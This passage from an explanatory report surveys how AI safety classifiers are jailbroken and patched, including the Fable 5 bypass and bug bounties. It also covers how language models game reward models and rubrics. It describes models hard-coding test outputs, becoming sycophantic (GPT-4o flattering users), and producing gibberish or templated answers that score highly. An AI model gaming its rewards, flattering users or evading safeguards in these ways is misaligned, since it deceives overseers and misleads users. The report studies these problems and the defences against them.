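Further testing found jailbreaks that exploited the way the original classifiers judged questions and answers separately. Such jailbreaks can also make the chatbot's answers worse, because a prompt that confuses the classifier may also confuse the chatbot. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) measured this effect in *Constitutional Classifiers++* using difficult science questions. Claude Opus 4 normally got 74% right, but only 49% under one attack and 32% under another. The large gap between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find methods that reduce accuracy less.

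The researchers first replaced the classifier that checked only the user's message with one that reads the answer together with the question. They then reduced the cost by running a cheap check on everything and a more expensive one only on suspicious exchanges. In the final version, the cheap check is a probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that Claude computes anyway while writing its answer. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines their scores as

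0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

Cunningham and colleagues tested each design with red-teamers and on real traffic. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got sufficiently detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

| Design | Computing cost (original = 100) | High-risk jailbreaks found | Queries by red-teamers | Real traffic refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
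| Original | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer together | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The classifiers' use of compute has clearly fallen. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final system uses roughly 1% as much compute as the chatbot itself. It also reports an 87% drop in refusals, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%. Compared with the original design as rebuilt for these tests, however, refusals fell by only about a third, and the two-stage version without the probe had an even lower refusal rate.

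The evidence that the final design is harder to jailbreak is weaker. At the original design's rate, testers would have found an average of 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 queries, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The three newer designs together had 8 in 993,000 queries, compared with about 19 expected at the original rate. This is better evidence of an improvement, although the tests used different models and did not always use the same questions or rewards.

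Bounties can also miss exploits that more skilled attackers would find. No participant found a universal jailbreak of the two-stage version without the probe, but Cunningham and colleagues say in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty found one, using automated tools and substantial effort.

### Retraining on a few examples

Since no classifier has stopped every attack, developers also need to patch quickly. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether a filter could learn to block a new kind of jailbreak from very few examples. They used six kinds of attack against three language models, each protected by a filter on the user's messages. For each kind of attack, they had a language model generate 1,000 examples similar to the observed ones, then retrained the filter on these and on harmless messages.

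One observed example of each kind of attack was enough to cut the success rate of those attacks more than 240-fold, and that of variants the filter hadn't seen more than 15-fold. Retraining with the generated examples left an average success rate of 1.3% across both sets of attacks, compared with 12% without them. Refusals of harmless messages increased only slightly.

These results show that retraining can work with far less data than Lowd and Meek used. But the researchers prepared the variants themselves, so nobody was searching for a way past the retrained filter. Ren and colleagues found that an attacker who could search again still often beat a retrained AI-text detector, so the 15-fold reduction probably overstates how well retraining works against an attacker who keeps adapting.

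The developer also can't retrain until it notices the jailbreak. In Facebook's attack-and-defence cycle, retraining shortens the response but doesn't help detect attacks sooner. Peng and colleagues therefore think retraining suits cases where each failure does little harm, and warn against relying on it alone when a single answer could be disastrous. Anthropic later included rapid response in the safeguards plan for its more capable models, alongside classifiers, monitoring, access controls and a bug bounty.

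### The Fable 5 patch

Anthropic had to patch a classifier under much greater pressure in June 2026. It released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, with classifiers meant to stop people using it for cyberattacks. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers got past the classifiers and had the model identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one.

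On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. It then trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the restrictions on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

Those 18 days are a poor measure of how long the patch took, because Anthropic doesn't say when it finished the new classifier and the period included discussions with the government. Attackers also couldn't look for a way around the patch while the model was offline. The 99% applies only to the reported technique, and Peng and colleagues' results suggest the figure would be lower for variants.

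The patch made the classifiers flag more harmless coding requests, though Anthropic doesn't say how many. Fable 5's classifiers already had an unusually wide safety margin, meaning they blocked many requests that were probably harmless. Anthropic argues that the Amazon technique only got requests within this margin past the classifiers, because every other model it tested, including some much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. If so, the researchers got past the classifiers without obtaining anything dangerous. CNAS described the severity of the bypass as still contested in late June.

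Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that 11 jailbreaks already known to the bug-bounty company 0DIN also worked on Fable 5 on its first day. The count had been 130 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 91 for Opus 4.8. If all 11 were among the 91, about 12% of the exploits that worked on Opus 4.8 transferred to Fable 5. This share is s in the earlier formula for rotation. The true share may be higher because the suspension cut the testing short. The figures come from a company that sells this kind of testing, and some of the improvement may be due to Fable 5 refusing more requests of every kind.

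### Bounties, private reports and publication

Publishing a working jailbreak informs the developer and potential attackers at the same time. A private report gives the developer a head start, but only if it reaches the developer first. In the Fable 5 case, the findings also reached US officials. On the day the government ordered access suspended, Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that the government had provided only verbal evidence of a jailbreak. CNAS says the government acted after Anthropic failed to fix the problem immediately. The two accounts leave unclear how long Anthropic had to respond.

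Bounties give people a reason to report an exploit privately, but the payment rules affect what they look for. Participants in the paid exercise earned their reward once an answer had half the detail of an unprotected model's, so they had little reason to look for a more powerful method. Anthropic started another invitation-only bounty in May 2025, and it also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks for biological threats that people had found on social media or public forums. Those reports could help it discover a published exploit sooner, though not before attackers could see it.

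After the Fable 5 suspension, Anthropic opened a bounty for cyber jailbreaks and said it was creating a team to monitor reports around the clock. It also drafted a scale with other companies for deciding which reports are urgent. The scale is based on how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many tasks it works for, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to obtain. IT Brief New Zealand describes the example of Log4Shell, a well-known software flaw. Finding it before its disclosure would have counted as a major gain for an attacker, but finding it now would count as no gain because ordinary scanners can detect it.

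Neither Anthropic nor CNAS reports how often each route alerted a developer before an attacker used the exploit. CNAS wants the US government to run a permanent process for receiving jailbreak reports, reproducing the attacks and deciding what to publish. Independent testing matters more when the details stay private, because outside researchers can't check the patch. Anthropic says government researchers tested Fable 5's safeguards before and after the patch and found both versions extremely strong, but it doesn't give the test results.

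## Reward models used to train language models

Training a language model against a reward model is an automated search for answers that score highly. This search is far more thorough than the one Anthropic pays people to do for exploits in its safety classifiers.

### From comparisons to a score

The developer first collects comparisons, in which an annotator sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The usual way to turn these choices into scores is the Bradley–Terry model. If r_A and r_B are the scores of answers A and B, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

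P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 10 to every score doesn't change it.

The reward model is usually a language model with an extra output that scores an answer with a single number. Training adjusts the model to make the annotators' choices as probable as possible, by minimising −ln P for each pair of answers, where P is the probability the model gives to the annotator's choice. This loss is 0.31 if the model scores the preferred answer one point higher than the other, and 1.31 if it scores it one point lower.

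A reward model can be a rough guide to what people prefer. Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, trained reward models on two public datasets and found that they matched the recorded preference on only 63% and 69% of new pairs.

Developers use the scores in two main ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the developer keeps the one that scores highest. In reinforcement learning, the training algorithm changes the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Developers often subtract a penalty from the score for moving too far from the original model, which they measure as KL divergence. The divergence is zero if the two models give every answer the same probability, and it grows as their probabilities differ more. For best-of-n, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 5.9 when choosing from 1,000 answers.

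### How quality falls while the score rises

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI made the first careful measurements of this problem, which they call overoptimisation, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge answers at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They had it label 100,000 comparisons and used most of these to train smaller proxy models. They then selected answers with high proxy scores, or trained a language model to produce them, and checked the gold scores of the same answers.

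One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The table shows which answer a small proxy model ranked highest as the number of answers increased.

| Answers to choose from | Highest-scoring answer | Proxy score | Gold score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A ramble about mussels | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
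| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

In one example, the proxy reward model gives its highest score to the correct answer when there are 10 to choose from, but to a nonsensical one when there are 100. The gold model makes mistakes too, since it scores the wrong answer, "pothole", above the correct one, "sponge".

Results for a single question are erratic, but averages over many questions follow smooth curves. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the improvement in the gold score is

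best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β ln d).

Here α reflects how fast quality improves at first and β how fast the proxy's errors offset that improvement, and both depend on the reward model. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, for example, taking the best of 6 answers would improve quality by 0.74, the best of 147 by 1.00, and the best of 22,000 by only 0.75, although the proxy score would rise each time. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

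Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to training that pushes answers outside the range the reward model learned from. Random errors in the score don't explain it. Suppose the score is true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same spread. Answers that score two points above average are then, on average, one point above average in true quality, and answers that score four points above are two points above. Average quality keeps rising with the score, at half the rate.

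Larger reward models were harder to game. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A larger language model gained less from training, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence from the original model. The KL penalty only had the effect of stopping training early, because the gold score at any given KL divergence was the same with or without it. The researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

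Their formula also estimates how much a developer would gain by training a new reward model on fresh comparisons between rounds of training. With k equal rounds, the peak would be k times as far away and k times as high. That seems implausible for large k. Gao and colleagues didn't test this estimate, and they expect the formula to fail when rounds become very short.

### What later work changed

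Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the curve for reinforcement learning also fits these methods, using GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality. Overoptimisation therefore doesn't require a separate reward model. Correcting for the length of answers didn't eliminate it, and may have made it worse.

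The 2022 experiments showed that more comparisons help but didn't produce a clear formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive one for a simplified case in which the quality of each possible answer is an independent draw from a normal distribution. The improvement can't exceed

σ × √(2 × min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the spread in quality, K is the KL divergence the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt.

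If p is 1%, then 300,000 comparisons limit the improvement to 4.2σ, and 30 million limit it to 5.2σ, so a hundred times as much data raises the limit by less than a quarter. The formula also suggests stopping training at a KL divergence of about ln(pM). Beyond that, the data can't support any more improvement, and each extra unit of divergence requires roughly 2.7 times as many comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues tested the general form of this law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of up to 4 billion parameters, and up to 300,000 comparisons. This form explained between 97% and 99% of the variation. As in the 2022 experiment, the gold model was another AI system, so neither experiment measures the gap between a reward model and what people want.

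### Why hiding the criteria does little

A spammer has to send test messages to learn a filter's weights, and the operator can limit those messages or return misleading results. Someone training a language model has less room to do this, because the model receives a score for every answer it writes and the training works only if those scores are accurate. Lowd and Meek's most thorough attack on a naive Bayes filter used about 62,000 queries. In the experiment in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish* (Zhang, Huo and colleagues, 2026), each training step scored eight answers to each of 64 prompts, so a run would pass 62,000 scores in about 121 steps.

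Zhang and colleagues tested whether scores alone were enough to discover that a reward model would accept nonsense. They had a language model write answers, then destroyed the meaning by replacing every token with a different one according to a fixed scheme. In one version they shuffled the vocabulary, and in the other they looked up one model's token numbers in another model's vocabulary. The reward model scored the scrambled text, and the training algorithm adjusted the language model using only that score.

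They attacked two reward models, one based on Llama and one on Qwen. The Llama model had come first on a public benchmark for reward models. The table compares the scores with those of answers written by GPT-5.

| Text | Llama: average score | Llama: beat GPT-5 | Qwen: average score | Qwen: beat GPT-5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | – | 8.1 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | 0% | −7.9 | 1% |
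| Trained, other model's vocabulary | 33.6 | 97.6% | 16.9 | 97.9% |
| Trained, shuffled vocabulary | 43.8 | 100% | 14.8 | 92.9% |

Only 9 of 800 answers with the shuffled vocabulary outscored GPT-5's before training against the Llama model, but all 800 did afterwards. One of these, which was meant to be a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, consisted largely of programming terms and scraps of several languages. Random tokens scored badly, so the training had found particular patterns that the reward models scored highly, and not just any nonsense would have worked.

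Some of those patterns were fragile. With the other model's vocabulary, cutting the last 256 tokens from a 2,048-token answer reduced the average score against the Llama model from over 30 to about 7, well below GPT-5's score. A length limit would have stopped that exploit, though a writer trained under the limit might have found another.

This is a worst case for a reward model. Ordinary training doesn't scramble the text, and it often penalises the model for moving away from normal language. Zhang and colleagues switched that penalty off. A developer would also notice at once if a chatbot began to answer in gibberish. But the experiment shows that a program can find exploits without access to the reward model's weights or any description of what it rewards.

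Knowing the criteria might still shorten the search. Pathmanathan and Huang provide some indirect evidence by comparing ways of finding answers that a reward model scores wrongly. One method had a language model rewrite answers using a list of attributes likely to affect people's preferences, and another made random changes. Both could find bad answers that scored too high, which are the ones that matter for gaming, but neither was much good at finding good answers that scored too low. A method guided by the reward model's own scores found both kinds.

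The list therefore wasn't essential for finding exploits. But it described what people tend to prefer, which may differ from the quirks of a particular reward model. A language model with information about those quirks might exploit them much sooner, and neither experiment tested that.

### Sycophancy in GPT-4o

One highly public failure of a reward signal involved no attacker. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

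OpenAI had been training GPT-4o partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes the company's 29 April statement that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". According to DeepLearning.AI's *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, these ratings also weakened the influence of other reward models.

Before the release, some of OpenAI's testers felt that the new model was slightly "off", but OpenAI had asked them to concentrate on tone and style and hadn't mentioned sycophancy. The company's automated evaluations found no problem. Users also responded well to the update in A/B tests, which give some users the new version and others the old one, and OpenAI decided to release it.

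Those A/B tests were a poor check on this fault because, like the thumbs-up button, they recorded whether people liked the answers at the time. A model trained to win approval could be expected to pass them. The testers' unease was more useful evidence because the model hadn't been trained to reduce it.

OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April, three days after releasing it. The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) reports Sam Altman's announcement on 29 April that free users were back on the old version and paying users would follow within hours. The three days don't measure how quickly the exploit developed, because that happened during training and isn't dated in OpenAI's account of the release. The reward signal still had to be fixed after the rollback.

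Publishing the reward formula beforehand would probably have made little difference to the model's behavior, because users could click on answers they enjoyed without knowing how OpenAI weighted their ratings. But publishing it might have helped outsiders predict the problem.

### Patching a reward model with its own mistakes

Developers can also search for exploits and add them to the reward model's training data. Pathmanathan and Huang find exploits by steering a language model as it writes. To produce bad answers with high scores, they use a model trained on reversed preferences, which tends to write bad answers. At each step, they take the most likely next tokens and choose among them mainly by the reward model's score, favoring high scores. To produce good answers with low scores, they use a model trained on the normal preferences and favor low scores instead.

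They applied this method to the 5% of training pairs that the reward model had learned best, because they considered those pairs the most influential. They kept the new answers that the reward model ranked wrongly, paired each with an original answer in the correct order, and trained a new reward model on the original and new pairs together. This added about 10% to the data, since each original pair could supply two new ones.

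The new reward models did better on average when another language model padded answers, repeated harmful phrases or misspelled harmful words, but slightly worse when it put harmful words in capitals. Agreement with the recorded preferences on ordinary pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7% on one dataset and from 68.8% to 67.0% on the other. Each dataset had 512 test pairs, so the drops were three pairs and about nine pairs, and either could be chance.

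Pathmanathan and Huang then trained language models against the patched reward model and found them slightly less harmful and about as readable as before. They don't claim that the patch covers every exploit. Their robustness tests, like Peng and colleagues' jailbreak tests, used variants prepared in advance and didn't include a new search for exploits.

### An auditor inside the reward model

Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, did repeat the search for exploits after a patch. They trained a language model, the Hacker, to get high scores from a fixed reward model, and a classifier, the Auditor, to tell the Hacker's exploits from genuine answers using the numbers the reward model computes before it produces a score. They also rewarded the Hacker for getting past the Auditor, and updated the Auditor when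 the Hacker began to succeed.

Next they froze the Auditor and used it to train a new language model. The Auditor estimated the probability that each answer was genuine, and they multiplied the answer's score by that probability squared or cubed. In a test on high-scoring answers, the Auditor gave genuine answers an average probability of 0.89 and exploits 0.21. Squaring these would leave a typical genuine answer with 79% of its score and a typical exploit with 4%.

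For comparison, they used the Hacker's exploits to retrain the reward model, then trained a language model against the patched version. The table gives their results for Llama-3.1-8B. Sycophancy here means giving up a correct answer when the user disagrees, and code gaming includes hard-coding the outputs that a test checks for.

| Training | Sycophancy | Helpfulness score | Answer length (tokens) | Code gaming | Code passing held-out tests |
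| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1% | 44.8 | 142 | 3.8% | 31.6% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6% | 79.2 | 341 | 56.9% | 37.1% |
| With a KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 261 | 43.7% | 34.8% |
| Retrained reward model | 43.1% | 70.4 | 184 | 32.3% | 36.8% |
| With the Auditor | 36.4% | 78.6 | 157 | 18.4% | 38.4% |

Retraining removed about 73% of the increase in sycophancy and 79% of the extra length, but only 46% of the increase in code gaming. The rest of that increase either persisted despite retraining on examples of code gaming or came back in a new form. Retraining also lowered helpfulness by nearly 9 points, about as much as the KL penalty did. The Auditor did better on every measure and barely lowered helpfulness.

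Beigi and colleagues explain the difference by saying that retraining is a one-time fix that a language model can eventually get around, while the Auditor checks every answer throughout training. This is only partly convincing, because the Auditor was also frozen during that training, and a retrained reward model also scores every answer. The Auditor may have had better information. For the same high-scoring answers, the reward model's scores averaged 0.91 for genuine answers and 0.89 for exploits, so the scores barely reflected a distinction that was still present in the model's internal numbers.

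The overlap also means capping high scores wouldn't help. Among the highest-scoring code answers in one analysis, 303 were exploits and 2 were genuine.

The Auditor wrongly flagged 4.4% to 6.8% of genuine answers, depending on the task, and genuine answers lost about a fifth of their reward overall. It also partly changed their ranking, so the language model got a less precise signal about which of them were best. Making the Auditor stricter reduced gaming further but eventually made the answers worse. The method also requires access to the reward model's internal numbers, which the model's developer has but a customer might not.

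Exploits appeared at different speeds. In coding, the score and the model's true performance diverged early and abruptly, once the model learned to exploit the tests. With sycophancy, the two rose together for a long time before diverging, so a developer who checked only the early stages would have seen nothing wrong. Beigi and colleagues write that true performance in coding fell below its starting level, but their results table shows more code passing the held-out tests than before training. The two results may come from different points in training.

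### Which exploits transfer

An exploit that works on one reward model may also work on others trained on similar comparisons. None of these studies measures this directly, but a defence that Beigi and colleagues tried gives a rough indication. They averaged the scores of several independently trained reward models, which should weaken any exploit that works on only one of them. For Llama-3.1-8B, averaging removed 61% of the extra length, 53% of the increase in sycophancy and only 31% of the increase in code gaming. The remaining exploits probably worked on most of the models at once. If so, replacing one reward model with another trained on the same data would do little to stop them.

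Another method of finding exploits looks for answers that one reward model scores highly and another doesn't, so it misses exploits that work on both. When Beigi and colleagues patched a reward model using this method, sycophancy was 47.6%, compared with 43.1% after retraining on the Hacker's exploits.

Zhang and colleagues trained a separate attack for each of two reward models and didn't test the gibberish found for one on the other. The patterns differed between the two models, so these exploits may transfer less well than flattery or length, which people often reward too.

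Gaming can also spread between tasks. When Beigi and colleagues trained a Hacker model only to game coding tests, its rate of sycophancy rose from 36.2% to 58.7%. Training on sycophancy also raised the rate of code gaming, from 4.2% to 28.3%.

Detection transferred less evenly across tasks. An Auditor trained on sycophancy could recognise padded answers, and one trained on length could recognise sycophancy. Given one exploit and one genuine answer, they picked out the exploit about 76% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The figure was only 55% to 62% between coding and the other two tasks, so a developer would need examples of code gaming to catch it reliably.

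## Changing the scoring rubric during training

A reward model's criteria are encoded in its parameters, so changing one means retraining the model. A rubric is instead a written list of what a good answer to a particular prompt should do, with points assigned to each criterion. A language model judges whether the answer meets each criterion, and the reward is the points earned divided by the total available, so an answer that earns 6 out of 10 points scores 0.6. Developers use rubrics to train models on tasks such as medical advice, where there is often no single correct answer.

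Researchers can change a rubric partway through training while keeping the same judge, prompts and language model. This lets them isolate the effect of changing the rubric, which nobody could do with Colombia's poverty score or Google's rankings.

### Learning to satisfy the wording

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes a rubric with 16 criteria for a question about the ages at which children get nursemaid's elbow, a common elbow injury. Some criteria concern the substance of the answer, such as the correct age range. Others require a section titled "Upper Age Limit", the exact phrase "ligament laxity", or two synonyms for the injury, each used at least twice, which may not help a parent who only wanted to know the ages.

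Criteria that appear in many rubrics are easier to exploit. If every rubric awards points for being "well-organized", a model can learn to earn them by opening each answer with a bulleted summary.

Yang and colleagues trained models of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters on medical and science rubrics. The training judge was GPT-4o mini, which is cheap enough to mark every answer. Every 20 steps, they tested each model on separate questions with different rubrics, and both GPT-4o mini and a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, marked the answers. The stronger judge costs 20 times as much and can also be wrong. A constant gap between the two judges' scores might only mean that one is stricter, so Yang and colleagues checked whether the gap widened during training.

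With a fixed rubric, the two judges' scores diverged. In medicine, both scores for the largest model rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31%. It then fell while the training judge's score climbed to 72%, and the gap grew from 29 to 44 points. In science, the stronger judge's score fell 22 points from its peak. Gao and colleagues had found the same rise and fall with reward models. Late in training, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder lists, and in science every answer reached the length limit.

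### Dropping criteria at random

Rubric Dropout ignores a random share of the criteria at each training step. The reward becomes

Σ mₖwₖsₖ / Σ mₖwₖ,

where wₖ is the weight of criterion k, sₖ is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not, and mₖ is 1 if the criterion counts at this step and 0 if not. At least three criteria always count. The training algorithm compares 16 answers to the same prompt, so all 16 face the same criteria, and the next step brings a new draw.

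Here is an invented rubric with five criteria and a total weight of 10. One answer is plain and the other follows a template.

| Criterion (weight) | Plain answer | Template answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gives the correct ages (3) | Met | Met |
| Explains the cause (2) | Met | Not met |
| Says when the injury becomes rare (2) | Not met | Not met |
| Uses headings (2) | Not met | Met |
| Ends with a summary (1) | Not met | Met |
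| **Score on all five** | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| **Score if the third and fourth don't count** | 0.83 | 0.67 |

The template answer always wins under the full rubric. There are ten ways to drop two of the five criteria, and it wins in five of them, loses in three and ties in two.

The template is therefore still ahead more often than it is behind. Training averages over many steps, so one might expect the template to win anyway. Yang and colleagues show that dropout changes only the scale of an answer's expected advantage (before the algorithm standardises the scores). Dropout also adds noise, and it adds more to an answer whose lead depends on a single criterion. If one answer leads by 3 points on one criterion and another leads by 1 point on each of three, the first gets a signal with three times the variance. This might slow the learning of narrow tricks more than that of broad improvements,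 but Yang and colleagues offer it only as an intuition.

### How much dropout helped

The table shows the stronger judge's scores for the largest model. "Late" means the average over steps 400 to 600, and the gap is the training judge's score minus the stronger judge's over the same steps.

| Criteria dropped | Medicine: peak | Medicine: late | Medicine: gap | Science: peak | Science: late | Science: gap |
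| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 40.3 | 67.5% | 50.4% | 37.2 |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 38.7 | 69.4% | 56.8% | 29.9 |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 38.4 | 69.8% | 57.4% | 29.5 |

Dropout slowed the decline but did not prevent it. In science, the score fell 21.5 points between its peak and step 600 with the fixed rubric and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped, about a quarter less. Dropout kept its advantage when Yang and colleagues extended training to two full passes through the data.

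The science result looks fairly solid, since dropout beat the fixed rubric by 2 to 7 points at both dropout rates and all three model sizes. The medical gains are smaller and may be partly luck. Yang and colleagues ran almost every setup only once, but they trained the 4-billion-parameter medical model twice with half the criteria dropped. One run averaged 26.2% and the other 23.1%, compared with 23.2% for the fixed rubric. The 3-point gain they report for that model comes from the better run. Differences of a point or two elsewhere are therefore hard to interpret, including those behind their recommendation to drop 30% to 50% of the criteria.

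Dropout is weaker when several criteria in a rubric reward the same thing, as they often do. The nursemaid's elbow rubric has three criteria about the injury becoming rarer after age 5. If each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, a sentence stating this fact still earns points 87.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped similar criteria and dropped each group as a unit, which raised the stronger judge's scores late in training by a further 0.8 to 2.8 points across subjects and model sizes. However, the 2.8-point gain comes from the medical model that they trained twice with each method, and in the other pair of runs grouping scored 1.1 points lower.

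They also tried POW3R, a method that changes the criteria's weights at every step to favour those on which the current answers differ most. It did slightly worse than the fixed rubric, with a late score of 27.0% in medicine, and the stronger judge rejected more of the criteria that the training judge had accepted. This single run of a modified version of POW3R suggests that frequent change doesn't help if it gives more weight to the criteria the model is already learning to game.

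Dropout leaves most of the judge's errors in place. At step 600 in medicine, with a fixed rubric, the judge GPT-4o mini wrongly accepted 41.5% of the criteria, as measured against a stronger judge. When half the criteria were dropped during training, it still wrongly accepted 37.9%. It hardly ever rejected criteria that the stronger judge accepted. A model that has learned to pass off vague sentences as explanations can do so on whichever criteria are being scored.

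### Rubrics that respond to the model

Other researchers rewrite the rubric as the model learns. *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a second language model to write new rubrics at every step. The second model is rewarded for criteria that distinguish between the current answers, cover different qualities, resemble a reference rubric and help the first model improve its answers.

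On a hard medical test, their 4-billion-parameter model earned 36.6% of the available points, compared with 27.8% after training on the fixed reference rubrics and 22.5% with no training. These task scores are weak evidence about gaming because DeepSeek-V3.2 judged the answers both in training and in the final test. Yang and colleagues' fixed medical rubric would also have looked successful if only the training judge's scores had been considered, since those kept rising while the stronger judge's fell.

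The experiment also doesn't separate the effect of changing the criteria from the effect of having better ones. Training made only one pass through the questions, so even a fixed rubric scored each question at a single step. When Ding and colleagues stopped the rubric writer from learning, the results were still better than with the reference rubrics, though worse than with the full method. So some of the benefit must come from something other than rubrics adapting to the model, perhaps averaging over several rubrics for each answer.

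Changing the rubrics often doesn't seem to be enough. Another version of the method rewrote them just as often but had no reference rubric to guide the changes. The model trained this way scored 34.0% on the hard medical test, but its score on a second medical test fell from 56.0% before training to 41.7%, about the same as with the fixed rubrics. With the full method, the score on the second test rose to 60.5%. Keeping the new criteria close to a sensible reference seems to have mattered more on that test than replacing them at every step.

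*EvoRS* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does measure gaming. Every five steps, an AI agent based on GPT-5.4 checks recent answers and their scores for problems. It can change the criteria, how the judge scores them, and how the scores are combined. It tests several possible changes on the same answers and keeps the current system if none is clearly better. The judge, Qwen3.5-27B, stays the same throughout.

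They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on writing and roleplay for 120 steps. They measured hacking by counting patterns that they had defined before comparing the methods and had hidden from the agent. Three newer models, none of which was the judge used in training, rated quality. Two of the comparison methods also adapt their criteria. RLER, which other researchers developed in 2025 to train the research assistant DR Tulu, adds criteria drawn from the model's current answers. OpenRS writes criteria by comparing pairs of answers.

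| Training | Writing: hacking rate | Writing: quality | Roleplay: hacking rate | Roleplay: quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 7.7% | 54.9 | 6.1% | 60.9 |
| One fixed rubric per task | 13.8% | 56.3 | 7.4% | 59.9 |
| Fixed rubric per prompt | 14.7% | 56.5 | 8.5% | 60.0 |
| RLER | 11.0% | 56.2 | 9.6% | 59.6 |
| OpenRS | 10.1% | 56.4 | 8.8% | 58.6 |
| EvoRS | 6.5% | 57.0 | 5.3% | 65.7 |

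Adapting the criteria alone had mixed results. On writing tasks, hacking increased about half as much with RLER as with a single fixed rubric. On roleplay tasks, RLER produced more hacking than either kind of fixed rubric. RLER was designed for research reports, and it might do better on those than on the quite different tasks Li and colleagues used. EvoRS was the only method that left hacking lower than before training.

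### Better criteria or changing criteria?

Li and colleagues tested whether EvoRS won simply because its agent ended up with a better reward system. They trained a model using that final system, unchanged, from the first step. Its roleplay quality was 60.6, slightly below the untrained model and 5.1 points below full EvoRS. When they let the agent change the criteria but not the scoring method, roleplay quality was 61.2. In writing, the two versions differed from full EvoRS by only 0.7 and 0.4 points.

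This is good evidence that the sequence of changes mattered in roleplay, but weaker evidence that change made the reward harder to game. The agent designed the final system around the faults of a partly trained model, so that system may have been a poor guide for a model at the start of training. Each change also brought in new information from GPT-5.4, which pure rotation would not do. Of these experiments, only Rubric Dropout changes which criteria count without adding or rewriting any, and its effect is more modest.

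The way a judge scores an answer can matter as much as the criteria. Li and colleagues used three methods to score 20 pieces of writing that invented authorities or showed similar signs of reward hacking. The pieces averaged 0.71 out of 1 on an overall quality rating, 0.96 on a checklist, and 0.42 under a method that deducted points for flaws. The checklist score was presumably high because an invented expert still counts as an expert. Adding more checklist items, or changing them often, might not have helped. During one training run, the agent added a penalty for flaws in writing, and hacking declined afterwards.

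None of these experiments changes the judge during training while keeping the rubric fixed, so they can't show whether rotating judges would work better than rotating criteria. Li and colleagues repeated the roleplay experiment on a larger model with two different judges, but each run used the same judge throughout. EvoRS beat the fixed rubrics by 4.3 points with one judge and 2.9 points with the other.

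### A hundred rounds of patches

In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested repeated patching in simulations of 72 sets of rules, 32 of them based on real regulations with known loopholes. In one simulation, a traveller earns a point for every dollar saved on a flight and 50 points for arriving. A language model proposes a plan without being told to look for loopholes, and a second model, Gemini 3 Flash, works out what would happen and awards the points.

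After each round, the system writes a rule against each successful exploit and adds it to the prompt for the next round. Any plan that breaks a rule gets no reward, but the scoring itself never changes. The model can see every rule it has to get around.

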